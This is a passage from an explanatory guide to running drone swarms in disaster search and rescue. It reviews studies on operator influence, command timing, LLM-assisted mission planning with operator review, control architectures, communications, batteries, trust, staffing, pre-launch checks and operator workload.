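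Fifteen computer scientists then tried the method while a simulated disaster moved across the map. They saw the maps as heat maps, which most of the 100 people in an earlier part of the study preferred for large swarms. With their help, the operator's map was more accurate than when the drones explored alone. It was about as accurate when they used the simpler method of clicking on areas as when they sent individual drones to places.

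High confidence in a square can mean either that drones have looked at it carefully or that the operator has told them to stay away, which would be dangerous in a real search. In the simulations, the extra confidence from a "stay away" command lasted for the rest of the run. Streets closed because of a power line could therefore look well searched although no drone had been there. A rescue team should keep closed areas on a separate map.

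### How much the operator's vote should count

Divband Soorati and colleagues average maps and do not count votes, but the question of how much influence to give the operator is easier to see with votes. Suppose all 20 drones in the flooded town have to choose between areas A and B, and 12 favour A while 8 favour B. The operator, who has spoken to a boat crew, favours B. If the operator's vote has weight w, B wins when

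**8 + w > 12, so w > 4.**

With an ordinary vote, the operator loses 12 to 9. If the operator's vote has a weight of 5, B wins 13 to 12. The same weight would overturn a split of 11 to 9 but not one of 13 to 7, so the weight determines how large a majority the operator can overrule.

Whether the operator's vote should have a weight above 4 depends on how accurate the operator and the drones are. Suppose exactly one area has people in it, the two areas are equally likely beforehand, and each drone is right with probability p, independently of the others. The four extra votes for A then make the odds in its favour (p/(1 − p))⁴ to 1. If p is 0.6, the odds are about 5 to 1, and the operator should prevail only if they are right more than about 84% of the time. If p is 0.7, the odds are about 30 to 1, and the operator has to be right more than about 97% of the time.

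However, drones' errors are rarely independent. If all 12 drones favour A because they detected the same warm school roof, their votes are worth little more than one observation, and a single report from the boat crew could reasonably outweigh them. The drones also have to recognise when the same operator vote has reached them by two routes, or they will count it twice.

### When the operator is wrong

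A heavy vote sways the swarm just as much when the operator is mistaken. If the people are in A, a weight of 5 sends 20 drones away from them even though most of the swarm was right. Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, studied this problem with a simulated swarm that chose the best of several sites, using rules based on how honeybees choose a nest. The operator could place weak or strong beacons. Weak beacons attracted only robots already exploring nearby. Strong beacons also called robots out from their base, and those robots ignored any site outside the beacon's range.

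The researchers first simulated a stubborn operator who kept promoting one site whatever the robots found. With strong beacons, this operator could make the swarm choose any site, however bad. With weak ones, the swarm more often chose the best site despite the operator. In another test, the best site lay behind robot-destroying traps that the simulated operator did not know about. The swarm lost at least 80% of its robots with strong beacons and at most 21% with weak ones.

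Real people complicated the picture. In a study with 36 volunteers, everyone used strong beacons, but some could have eight active at once and others only one. A third group had one beacon and software that limited how many robots it could call out. The table shows how many runs out of 12 ended with the best site:

| What the screen showed about the sites | Eight beacons | One beacon | One beacon with limiter |
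|---|---|---|---|
| Correct information | 6 | 11 | 9 |
| Best site missing | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Most or all qualities wrong | 11 | 7 | 5 |

Volunteers with eight beacons did best when their information was bad. Ashcraft and colleagues observed that these volunteers explored more and checked what the screen showed, which the stubborn simulated operator never did. The limiter had worked well with simulated operators but came last overall with real ones. With only 12 runs in each cell, the exact numbers are uncertain, but the interaction between influence and information quality was statistically significant. Overall, people were useful. The swarm found the best site in 60% of their runs, compared with 34% of simulated runs without an operator.

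For the flooded town, this suggests that the operator should check a phone report before sending the whole swarm. The operator can send two drones to the care home and move the rest only when the pictures confirm the report. If someone may be drowning, more drones should go immediately, but the operator should still watch for the first pictures and be ready to redirect the drones.

Strong influence also kept some swarms from reaching a decision. With eight beacons, 7 of 36 runs ended without one, compared with 1 of 36 with a single beacon. Some volunteers kept calling robots to one place after another, so the swarm never had time to agree.

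### Why a second command can come too early

Swarms can do better if the operator waits before giving the next command, an effect called neglect benevolence. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) had 21 volunteers guide 40 simulated wheeled robots around a 100 by 100 metre square to find 40 targets. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it together, so keeping the group close mattered.

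Each time a volunteer commanded a new heading, every robot misjudged it by its own random error, often by tens of degrees, so the robots fanned out. Every two seconds, each robot then turned to the average of its own heading and those of its neighbours. After enough rounds, robots that were still in contact moved the same way. But they could sense neighbours only within 4 metres. If a second command came before the robots had agreed, new errors made them fan out again from positions that were already too spread out. Some lost contact with the rest, and averaging could no longer bring them back.

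Volunteers could also order the robots to keep between 1.5 and 3 metres apart, which held the group together. This order could also come too early, because a robot worked out its neighbours' headings by watching them move, and neighbours that were shuffling into position gave misleading readings. Volunteers who used the order frequently had better connected groups, but those groups strayed further from the intended heading. Others used it less and got more accurate headings but covered less ground. Volunteers found about the same number of targets with either strategy.

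Every volunteer did the task under three conditions:

| Average per mission | No delay | 10-second delay each way | Same delay, with predicted positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the group | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

The connectivity score is zero for a group that has split and rises as more robots are in contact with each other. With the delay, volunteers waited to see what a command had done before giving another, and their groups held together better. But they found fewer targets, since a connected group may be going the wrong way. The evidence that waiting helps is also indirect, because Walker and colleagues did not assign anyone a waiting time.

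Delay makes good timing harder because the operator sees the swarm as it was 10 seconds ago, and a command takes another 10 seconds to arrive. At 8 metres per second, a search drone flies 160 metres in those 20 seconds. An operator who sees no reaction may assume that the command failed and send a correction, which arrives while the drones are still settling after the first command. In the third condition, operators were helped by seeing where each robot would be when a command took effect, assuming the robot kept its speed and heading. The number of targets they found no longer differed significantly from the number found in the condition without delay.

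Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, later proved that neglect benevolence exists for a class of linear systems and gave an algorithm for finding the best moment to send a command. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, found that people can learn to come close to the best timing, and that they do better when the display shows the robots' progress towards agreement.

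A rescue team can measure how long its own swarm takes to settle after each kind of command. Drones with good compasses may settle much faster than Walker and colleagues' robots. The control software could then show what share of the drones have reached the new heading, and hold back routine commands until, say, nine in ten have. An order to clear the path of a helicopter should go out immediately, even if it splits the group.

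### Instructions in plain language

With all these methods, the operator has to translate "the care home is flooding" into a behaviour, a mark or a play. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents LLM-CRF, a system that uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to do this translation. The operator speaks or draws on an image, and other models transcribe the speech and describe the camera images. The language model then writes down the task, target, priority, restrictions and area in a fixed format. Using a file of search tactics and drone specifications, it divides the task among the drones and writes a program for them to run.

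Before anything flies, the operator sees a short summary of the plan and can open the model's reasoning and the program. If the operator rejects the plan and explains why, the model makes a new one. The operator reviews the plan as a whole, but not each movement.

Ten drone operators, from novices to experts, tested the system in a simulator. Each tried four methods in 10 disaster scenes, for a total of 400 trials. Three drones had to map obstacles, search for survivors with an infrared camera and relay messages. A mission failed if a drone hit something, flew out of radio range or entered one of the dangerous wind zones that could appear after the first minute.

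| | Program written by hand | Language model alone | LLM-CRF without operator review | Full LLM-CRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that succeeded | 87% | 11% | 62% | 94% |
| Survivors found | 93% | 69% | 80% | 95% |
| Mean time (seconds) | 1,295 | 393 | 387 | 463 |
| Workload (0–100) | 71.2 | 68.5 | 42.8 | 28.3 |

The full system took 64% less time than programming by hand. Workload fell by 42.9 points, or about 60%, which the paper misreports as 42.9%. These gains look large partly because the system was compared with writing Python, which operators would not choose to do during a flood. The results do not show whether speaking to a language model is faster or easier than drawing on a map or calling a play.

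The effect of operator review is more informative. Without it, 19% of missions failed because a drone flew into a new wind zone, 12% because the relay drone was badly positioned and 7% because of poor routes around obstacles. The planning model dates from 2023, and a current one would probably make fewer routing mistakes. But no model can plan around wind it has no information about. Ji and colleagues give the example of an operator who hears a weather alert and tells the system to avoid the northwest. The rise in success from 62% to 94% therefore reflects both checking the plan and adding outside knowledge, and the experiment did not separate the two. Oddly, workload was higher without review, perhaps because people found the failed missions frustrating.

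The experiment also left out much of what a swarm operator would face. It used no real drones, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that noisy or failing sensors remain a challenge. Every trial used the same basic mission, so we can learn little from the results about vague requests or a caller who gives the wrong street. The three drones, each with its own role in one program, were also a centrally planned team rather than a swarm in the sense used here. Karam, Nguyen and colleagues point out in *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) that the computing and communication demands on a central planner can become a constraint as the number of robots grows.

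A more cautious design would limit the language model to choosing among tested plays and filling in the place and the number of drones. The operator could then check a circle on the map instead of a page of code. If the link to the model failed, the drones would continue under their local rules.

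## Setting up a human-swarm team at a disaster site

An operator can call a play such as "check building" only if somebody has already written the rules individual drones follow to carry it out, and that work starts long before the flood. On the day, the team also has to get radio links working among concrete buildings, keep 20 drones supplied with batteries, and brief people who may have first met that morning.

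### From a wanted behaviour to one drone's rules

A rescue service might want its drones to cover every street and return to any street they have not seen for half an hour. An engineer has to turn that into rules about one drone's position, camera and nearest neighbours. The engineer can find out what a set of rules produces by running them and watching, which is slow but straightforward. Working backwards from the desired group behaviour to the rules is much harder.

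Sayama (2013), in *Guiding Designs of Self-Organizing Swarms*, knew of only one general method for designing a swarm's rules, which was to evolve them by keeping the best-performing variants. Evolved rules may work without anyone understanding why. Researchers can link the rules to the result mathematically for very simple behaviours, such as robots agreeing to go left or right, but *Environment induced emergence of collective behaviour in evolving swarms with limited sensing* (2022) notes that this link does not extend to flocking.

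The search grows quickly even in a small example. Suppose a drone sees either a warm shape or nothing at each step, and then turns left or right. The best turn may depend on everything the drone has seen so far. Over four steps there are 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 possible histories, and a complete rule book gives a turn for each. That makes 2³⁰ rule books, about a billion. If two drones can have different rule books, there are 2⁶⁰ pairs, about a billion billion. Giving both drones the same rules brings the number back to a billion, but real drones have far more than two possible sensor readings at each step and fly for thousands of steps.

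*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that finding the best rules for two or more robots is NEXP-complete when each sees only part of the situation. It follows, without any unproved assumption, that no method can solve every such problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the extra difficulty to the robots' lack of a shared picture. If every robot received all the others' observations, the problem would become a central planner's, which is easier but still hard.

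Ordinary messages between robots do not remove the difficulty. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) found that adding communication left the worst case as hard as before in every class of problem they studied, though they found fast, exact methods for some tasks with fixed goals. Engineers can also use rules that are merely good enough, but they have to retest them whenever the task, the drones or the number of drones changes.

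### Hand design, automatic design and demonstrations

In hand design, an engineer starts from a known behaviour such as flocking, adjusts the rules and tests them in simulation. People can read the resulting rules, which helps when the operator asks why the drones have bunched up over the market square. Garzón Ramos and Hauert (2024), in *Designing robot swarms*, compare this work to solving a puzzle. With enough time and expertise, the engineer can expect to find a solution, but must solve a new puzzle for each behaviour.

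Automatic design replaces the engineer's adjustments with a computer search. The engineer writes a score, such as the number of streets searched in 20 minutes, and the program looks for rules that raise it. One method can then serve many tasks, but the result depends on the score. If the score counts streets visited, the program may favour drones that fly too fast for their cameras to show anything. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (2017), a review, points out that these methods lack a theoretical foundation and rely on experiments to show that the rules work.

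In more recent projects, such as *Online automatic code generation for robot swarms* (2025) and *Auto-HSI* (2026), language models write the code during the mission. *Auto-HSI* also fits the controls to the individual user. This approach could give an operator a behaviour that nobody had prepared, but it leaves little time for testing, which is often the only way to find out what a swarm's code will do.

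The third approach is to let people demonstrate the task. For *EgoSwarm*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded about 50 hours of people working together, each wearing a head unit with six cameras, a motion sensor and a radio tag for measuring distances. They first trained a "teacher" model with access to all the recordings of a scene. They then trained a second model to imitate the teacher using only a single robot's sensor data, its recent history and short messages from its neighbours.

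Three wheeled robots with two arms each then ran copies of the second model, with no central server. They did three tasks:

- sorting laundry by handing garments from robot to robot and into baskets
- loading a box onto a cart, which took two robots, while the third waited to move the cart
- moving a flexible bundle of wires into position while holding it at several points

Each version of the system attempted each task 30 times:

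| Version | Mean success |
|---|---|
| Hand-written local rules | 18.9% |
| Trained on robot data alone | 22.2% |
| No messages between robots | 42.2% |
| Half of the human recordings | 53.3% |
| One central model using all the robots' views | 58.9% |
| Full EgoSwarm | 72.2% |
| Full EgoSwarm, 30% of messages lost and the rest 0.1 seconds later | 66.7% |

Adding the human recordings to the same robot data raised success by 50 points. Liu and colleagues did not test an equal amount of recordings of individuals, so this does not prove that recordings of groups are better. The tasks have little in common with an aerial search, for which there are few human demonstrations to copy. The method might suit ground robots that have to lift rubble together.

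Missing and late messages cost 5.5 points. That is 5 trials out of 90, few enough to be chance. The robots gave each message a weight of

**γ = e^(−aU − bT) × s(k(q − q₀))**

where U is the uncertainty about how the two robots are placed and what they are handling, T is the message's age and q is the quality of the link. The function s rises from 0 to 1 as the link improves past a threshold q₀, and a, b and k set how much each factor counts. An old message over a poor link therefore has little influence. When the researchers replaced this weighting with a simple choice to use or ignore each message, success fell to 45.6%.

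A rescue team could ask its supplier whether the drones discount old messages in a similar way. But the test dropped messages independently, and the training had included simulated losses. A drone behind a tower block may face a much harder condition, losing every message for several minutes.

### Central, layered or decentralised control

The designer must also decide whether to use a central planner, decentralised control, or a combination of the two. One combination is layered control, in which some robots direct others nearby, and another robot can take over if a leader fails.

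*Centralization vs. decentralization in multi-robot sweep coverage with ground robots and UAVs* (Jamshidpey, Wahby and colleagues, 2024) compared these arrangements in 2,000 simulated searches of an arena 4 metres square. Small ground robots had to visit all 256 squares of a grid, in most versions with help from drones overhead. With eight ground robots, the central and layered versions covered 99.9% to 100% of the squares. In the decentralised versions, the robots moved at random, either unaided or with drones warning them away from crowded areas. They covered about 92% of the squares and took roughly twice as long.

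The researchers then made robots fail during the search. With four of the eight stopped, the decentralised versions finished with about 80% coverage and the central and layered versions with about 60%, but the decentralised robots had up to three times as long to search. At equal times, the central and layered versions generally did as well or better, even though they did not change their routes after the failures.

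This does not prove that central control is better. The decentralised robots moved mostly at random, which is a weak method, and Jamshidpey and colleagues cite an earlier swarm that reached 99.7% coverage by using some robots as temporary beacons. They also did not test the loss of a supervising drone, the failure that decentralised control is supposed to withstand. In EgoSwarm's tests, the central model did worse than the decentralised one, so the result depends on the task and on how well each version is built.

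The argument for central control is stronger for oversight. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026), in *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, favour it for missions where failure could cost lives, because the operator has one plan to inspect and one place to change it. They rate decentralised control low for both predictability and working with people, and layered control medium for predictability and low for working with people. These ratings are judgements based on earlier literature. They also write that central control with backups is best on every measure, but in their table they rate it only medium for tolerance of failures and of poor communication, below both alternatives.

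Under decentralised control, a drone in the flooded town can still wait for an operator's approval before it marks a street as clear, whichever computer planned its route. The claim that an operator can hardly be in the loop with decentralised control is therefore too strong. But decentralised control does make it harder for the operator to see why the whole group is drifting east.

| | Central | Layered | Decentralised |
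|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator can inspect | One plan for all robots | The leaders' plan, with local variations | Positions and results, but no overall plan |
| If a searching robot fails | Its area waits until the planner reassigns it | A leader can reassign it, if programmed to | Others may cover it in time |
| If the coordinator fails | Everything stops, unless a backup takes over | Another robot takes over | There is no coordinator to lose |

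One of the largest field trials assigned work centrally. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes RISE, a system that a team led by Northrop Grumman built for OFFSET, a US military research programme on swarms in towns. When the operator ordered a task, a program on the ground collected bids from the robots based on distance, battery and condition, then assigned the work. The engineers chose this method because it made clear which robots would act and kept radio traffic down.

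The engineers also recognised that if their program failed or could not reach a robot, nobody could give that robot new work. A partner company's decentralised version let robots pick up tasks through their neighbours, and the engineers planned to move their own program onto the robots.

For the flooded town, a layered arrangement seems the best compromise. A ground computer could split the town into areas, and groups of drones could divide the streets in each area among themselves. The operator would have a plan to check, and a lost link would not stop the search. Zhou and Hunt's proposal, described earlier, is similar, but the team would have to test the switch between central and local control with its own drones.

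### Radio links and limited bandwidth

The RISE engineers began with ordinary Wi-Fi and fixed access points. They had to survey each site, find power and position the equipment before the robots could start. Even then, concrete buildings left large areas without a signal. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) describes a similar limitation in another OFFSET team's system, which used a mobile phone network. Its robots needed a clear line of sight to the base station, but buildings and trees often blocked it.

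RISE then switched to a mesh network, in which each robot passes on messages for others. A drone above the roofs can connect another in the street to the operator, and messages can take another route if a radio fails. Indoors, software placed some ground robots as relays so that others could send their maps out of the building. But if 4 of the 20 drones in the flooded town hover as relays, only 16 are searching, and the relays need fresh batteries too.

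The standard messaging software also could not handle more than a few tens of robots on the mesh. All the radios shared the same frequencies, so messages collided. The software then sent them again, which caused more collisions.

If each of n robots sends its position separately to every other robot, one round takes n(n − 1) messages, which is 380 for 20 robots and 39,800 for 200. If each robot instead sends one message to the whole group, the totals are 20 and 200, not counting relays. RISE switched to group messages, stopped resending less important data, and kept guaranteed delivery for messages that needed it.

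A rescue team therefore has to decide what to send over the network. Positions, battery levels and commands use little bandwidth, but live video from 20 drones could crowd them out. Drones can send a still image when they detect something and video only when somebody asks for it. RISE also had a separate emergency channel that could order every drone to land, so the operator could still stop the flight if the main network was jammed.

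### Launching, batteries and shared airspace

Small drones are awkward to launch in large numbers because their satellite positioning is imprecise. Brown and Adams report errors of up to 5 metres, on drones less than half a metre across. The minimum safe distance between two drones was 2 metres, but the crew aimed for 5. At Fort Campbell in Tennessee, a planned launch zone of about 1,500 square metres had room for only 206 of the intended 240 vehicles, even at the minimum distances. The zone the team finally used was close to power lines.

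Twenty drones in four rows of five, 5 metres apart, fit into 15 by 20 metres. The car park in the flooded town probably has that much space, but the drones may have to share it with boats on trailers, ambulances and spectators. Each drone also needs a clear path out. In the OFFSET system, a drone whose path was blocked had to hover and keep replanning. If this went on long enough, its battery ran low and it flew home without having searched anything.

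Launching in groups reduces crowding. Brown and Adams judged that 90 seconds between launches usually gave each group time to move away before the next took off. With a longer gap, the last group can end up taking off just as the first returns.

Batteries are another reason to spread out the launches. The OFFSET drones flew for only 10 to 20 minutes, and people changed their batteries by hand. Suppose each battery change takes 2 minutes in the flooded town. If all 20 drones launch and return together, the two helpers need 20 minutes to change all the batteries. If the drones launch about a minute apart, they also land about a minute apart, and the helpers can barely keep up. That still means about 55 changes an hour. If a battery takes an hour to charge, the team needs about 75 batteries and a generator that can charge 55 at once.

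The swarm may have to share the airspace with other aircraft. In the Guangxi floods, hundreds of volunteer pilots flew their own drones in one city. A rescue helicopter may also arrive with little warning. The swarm needs an agreed maximum height, blocks of airspace it may use, and a named person who can close a block. The operator should get these from whoever coordinates the aircraft, and load the height limit and airspace blocks before launch.

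### Teams who have never worked together

At a disaster, a boat crew from one county may have to rely on a drone team from another. People in such ad hoc teams need swift trust, a provisional trust in teammates they have just met. They base it largely on appearances and what they know about the organisation behind the equipment.

In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, Milivojevic, Sobhani and colleagues (2024) studied how robust this trust is. They recruited 20 members of the public, a police officer and a firefighter in a former department store in Bristol. All had limited or no experience with robots. Each person searched a room of about 200 square metres for imaginary gas leaks with two small wheeled robots. The person used a tablet to scan codes that stood for gas valves. Half the codes indicated a damaged valve, which the person then had to call a robot over to inspect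 too.

The participants believed that the robots were autonomous, but two experimenters were driving them. For half the participants, the robots stopped responding from the third minute to the sixth. The tablet showed a warning about a possible communications problem, and anyone who called a robot saw the message "Robot is unavailable".

After the task, people who had experienced the outage trusted the robots significantly less than the others. They had also sent more messages, about 35 compared with 12, and taken longer, 8 minutes 28 seconds compared with 6 minutes 15 seconds. They scanned more codes alone but did not complete significantly fewer joint inspections, so most of them still worked with the robots once the link returned.

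The interviews help explain the drop. Some people found the message rude or thought the robots were selfish, while others assumed the robots had more important work. One participant first suspected a technical fault but began to doubt the robots' integrity after three or four failed calls. When the robots responded again, some people regained part of their trust. One regained only half, because the robots might cut out again.

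The study was small, used only two robots and involved imaginary danger, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But a swarm in a town will lose links far more than once. The team has to decide before launch what the drones will do when this happens, and the operator should tell boat crews beforehand to expect lost links and how the drones will respond. A message such as "no contact with drone 7 since 14:32, last seen over Mill Street" is also more useful than "unavailable", because the crew can act on it.

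### Roles, training and what users asked for

At its last OFFSET exercise, RISE had one operator for as many as 174 robots. Whether one person can supervise that many in a rescue is a question about attention, but the operator was certainly not working alone. Over several exercises the team had arrived at five roles, each about as much as one person could handle:

- The **commander** set the goals and changed the plan, but did not command the robots.
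- The **operator** turned the plan into commands and reported what the robots found.
- The **health engineer** watched the network and dealt with faulty robots.
- The **field operations officer** ran launches, recovery and safety.
- The **field support** staff, eight or nine people, moved and maintained the robots.

With an engineer from the radio company, that made 13 or 14 people. The three people in our car park would have to cover the same jobs for 20 drones, leaving nobody to examine images while the operator deals with a failing link. A sensible start would be to add a fourth person for the images and a fifth for the network and faulty drones.

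In *Industry Led Use-Case Development for Human-Swarm Operations*, Clark, Naiseh and colleagues also separated the person who runs the swarm from the person who examines its findings. They asked 11 professionals who design or operate unmanned vehicles to plan missions with a swarm, and combined the results into a scenario about searching for survivors after a hurricane. In it, an operator assigns drones to tasks and blocks of airspace. An analyst checks the reported casualties, ranks them by urgency and chooses where to send rescuers.

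The combined plan shows the operator each drone's position, task, next planned action, battery level and connection status. The analyst gets images and casualty locations, along with how uncertain they are, and can ask for another picture. Both can see which parts of the map are unexplored or out of date, and a log records what the swarm has done. If communication breaks down, the drones follow instructions the operator set in advance.

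These requirements are reasonable, but all 11 professionals came from defence or maritime organisations. A rescue service should review the list with its own boat crews and incident commanders, who may care more about getting a street name over the radio than about knowing what a drone will do next.

There is little evidence on training. RISE had an interactive module that taught operators the basic commands, but the people at its last exercise were all experts on the system, and most had taken part before. Even they sometimes had trouble remembering the drawn symbols that called up its commands, because individual engineers had made them up. These exercises therefore cannot show how a rescue volunteer would do after a one-day course. The team should rehearse with the people who will be on duty, and the rehearsal should include a lost link, a faulty drone and a change of priorities.

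### A check before launch

The RISE team had about an hour before each run to place its robots, agree on a plan and test communications. A rescue team may have less, so it should do as much as possible before leaving its base. These checks are for the site:

| Check | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|
| Compare the software version and settings on every drone | One drone differs from the rest |
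| Fly four drones through a play that the team expects to use | The group splits, bunches up or stops |
| Switch on all 20 drones and send one to the far edge of the search area | Position reports arrive several seconds late or stop |
| Order one drone, then a group, to hold position | A drone carries on, or the screen does not show who received the order |
| Land one drone using the emergency channel | It keeps flying |
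| Compare drones' positions on the screen with the car park | Two drones overlap, or one appears in the river |
| Time three battery changes | They take more than 2 minutes each |
| Ask the air coordinator to read back the height limit and blocks | The answers differ from the operator's map, or nobody answers |
| Ask each person who may abandon a district, and what happens if the link drops | Different people give different answers |

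If the battery check fails, the team can launch ten drones and search more slowly. If the emergency landing fails, the team should keep the swarm on the ground until someone has fixed the fault.

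## Fitting the swarm to one operator's attention

A swarm can pass every check before launch and still produce more images, questions and warnings than one person can handle. Researchers call the number of robots that one person can supervise while the work meets the required standard "fan-out". In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) consider a universal figure impractical because the limit varies widely with the task, the controls and the robots' behaviour.

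Fan-out, the number of drones one operator can handle, varies widely with how much attention each drone needs. Suppose each drone needs 30 seconds of attention and can then work alone for 5 minutes. In those 5 minutes the operator can attend to ten other drones, so the fan-out is 11. If each drone can work alone for 20 minutes, the fan-out rises to 41. If the operator then spends 2 minutes on each drone, studying its images, it drops back to 11. Commanding the drones in groups of four raises it to 44. These figures are upper limits, because they assume that two drones never need help at once and that the operator never pauses.

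Estimates from practice differ just as much. *Fostering Trust Through User Interface Design in Multi-Drone Search and Rescue* (Ahlskog, Bahodi and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with ten Swedish rescue professionals after a simulated search. Some thought four or five drones would be manageable. In a US field trial, one operator deployed more than 100 robots. Much of the difference probably comes from what each person had to do.

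### How the OFFSET trial measured workload

The field trial was the last exercise of OFFSET, the US military programme described earlier, and took place in a mock town at Fort Campbell in November 2021. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports data from 12 shifts worked by the two people who took turns operating one team's robots. Both had worked on the system since 2017 and used its controls for several hours a week. During a shift, the operator stood in a room out of sight of the robots and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a 3D model of the town.

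The team wrote a mission plan in advance, divided into phases. The operator started each phase with a virtual button and could also call plays, such as filming a building from all sides. A central program usually chose suitable robots near the building, and each robot planned its own route. This made the robots a centrally assigned team rather than a swarm in the strict sense. Some of them were also simulated. On 16 November, the team set out 81 real drones and 10 real ground robots, and the operator deployed 74 of these in the first 35 minutes. The team later added 30 simulated robots, and the operator deployed 103 different robots.

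Researchers usually measure workload, the mental demand a task places on the operator, with a questionnaire afterwards, which can miss a peak that lasted two minutes. Adams and colleagues estimated it continuously, and they counted physical effort, speaking, listening and looking as well as thinking:

1. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. A microphone recorded the operator's speech, and a meter measured the noise in the room.
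2. Neural networks turned 30-second stretches of these readings into scores for thinking, physical effort, listening and speaking.
3. For looking, the researchers used a typical value from an earlier model, because the operator could not wear an eye tracker with the headset.
4. Every five seconds, the software combined the scores into one figure from 0 to 100.

The last step used the formula

**workload = 100 × (R + M) / 70.4**

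where R is the combined score for everything measured, M is the typical value for anything not measured, and 70.4 is the highest total in the earlier model. A result of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload, which can also harm performance.

### How often the operators were overloaded

| Period | Estimates in overload | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 shifts | 377 of 12,181 | 3.1% |
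| 16 November, first 35 minutes, with visitors watching | 70 of 432 | 16.2% |
| 16 November, rest of the shift | 57 of 1,216 | 4.7% |
| 17 November, high wind and network failures | 76 of 1,250 | 6.1% |
| 18 November, two operators sharing the work | 0 of 1,046 | 0% |

The 377 overload estimates, at five seconds each, total about 31 minutes in 17 hours. Eight of the 12 shifts had some overload, and none had underload. The average was 46.6.

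The longest overload lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds, on 17 November. The mobile network had been failing for most of an hour, and the operator was trying to send commands to 30 simulated robots through software that kept breaking down. The longest overload on 16 November lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds, while the operator was trying to work out which robots were still active, which ones the mock hazards had disabled, and which needed new batteries. The two longest overloads both came while the operator was dealing with faults or unclear information, so the number of robots alone does not explain them.

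The operators' accounts support this. Both said that choosing robots one by one added to their workload. On one shift, the central program might have picked real drones instead of simulated ones, so an operator had to select the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the crew in the launch area. On another occasion, position reports arrived at least half a minute late, which the operator described as "flying blind". Both also found it a burden to stop and talk to colleagues.

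The 3.1% is a rough figure. Adams and colleagues had trained their networks on people supervising a single simulated aircraft. The noise meter broke down on every shift, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values around the average. Stress raises heart rate, so the estimates showed heavy physical effort when the operator was barely moving, which probably exaggerated some peaks. But the estimates also used a fixed value for looking, which would hide peaks in a mostly visual job. The operators' own workload ratings, given every ten minutes, averaged only 33 out of 100. On 17 November, a distraction prevented a rating that was due during a peak.

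### What "one person can supervise 100 robots" means

The operator had a lot of help. Other people placed the robots, changed their batteries and watched for danger in the field. One person ran the central program from another part of the building. Another walked through the launch area with a device that revived drones disabled by the mock hazards. A team leader told the operator what to do next, and the experimenter passed on radio messages.

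The task also left out the hardest part of a search, which is deciding whether something like a blurred shape on a roof is a person. Printed square codes stood in for people and hazards, and the robots read them automatically. Adams and colleagues expect that a less reliable way of identifying things would increase workload.

The title of Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* is therefore accurate only in a limited sense. One highly trained person, with a crew and a prepared plan, launched and redirected about 100 robots, some of them simulated, and by a rough measure was rarely overloaded. The study had only two participants, both developers of the system. Twenty drones in the flooded town could demand more of the operator than those 100 robots did, because someone has to judge what the drones' cameras show.

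Dividing the area between two operators may help. On the last shift, one took the west side of the town and the other took the east. The operator with the sensors stayed below the overload line throughout and felt that the split reduced the workload. The other felt that it added work, because they had to warn each other about anything near the boundary.

### When the size of the swarm changes

A search swarm rarely stays the same size, since drones leave to change batteries and sometimes fail. Hunt and colleagues studied how such changes affect the person watching. They recruited 34 people online, 16 for one study and 18 for another, and showed them 7-second clips of drones in four colours flocking across a map. Partway through each clip, one drone vanished. Afterwards, participants named its colour and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7.

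In the first study, the clips showed between 4 and 20 drones, and the number changed by two or stayed the same from one clip to the next. For a given number of drones, workload was generally the same or higher after a decrease, and the same or lower after an increase, than when the number had stayed the same. A clip of 10 drones therefore tended to feel harder after one with 12 than after one with 8. The second study used 8 to 24 drones and changes of up to 16. The pattern held for changes of four, though less clearly for decreases, and disappeared for changes of eight or more.

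Hunt and colleagues suspect that a large jump makes people reset mentally, but they report no significance tests, and a simpler explanation is possible. People may rate each clip by slightly adjusting their last rating, which would make their ratings too high on the way down and too low on the way up. A big enough jump might make them rate the new clip from scratch.

Accuracy followed a different pattern. Small changes in the number made little difference, but people were less accurate after an increase of eight and more accurate after a decrease of eight. A sudden increase might therefore harm an operator's performance without showing up in their workload ratings.

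The participants only had to watch. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could do most such monitoring, and that a real operator would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. They suggest adding drones in small steps and using large changes in number to clear any lingering workload. The first suggestion would change little, because the drones in the flooded town already launch about a minute apart. The second could mean grounding eight of the 20 drones, and the evidence is too weak to justify losing 40% of the search.

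### How alerts queue up

Alerts fill the operator's time in the flooded town, such as a warm shape to identify or a question about where to go next. If each takes 30 seconds to check on average, the operator could answer 120 an hour by working without a break. Even at 108 an hour, alerts would sometimes pile up, because they arrive unevenly and some, such as a difficult image, take much longer to check than others.

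Queueing theory gives a simple result if the alerts arrive at random and the checking times have an exponential distribution, meaning many short checks and a few long ones. The mean time from an alert to its answer is

**W = 1/(μ − λ)**

where μ is the number of alerts the operator could answer in an hour and λ is the number that arrive. With μ = 120 and λ = 60, W is 1/60 of an hour, or 1 minute, including the 30 seconds for the check itself. The chance that an answer takes longer than a time t is e^(−(μ − λ)t).

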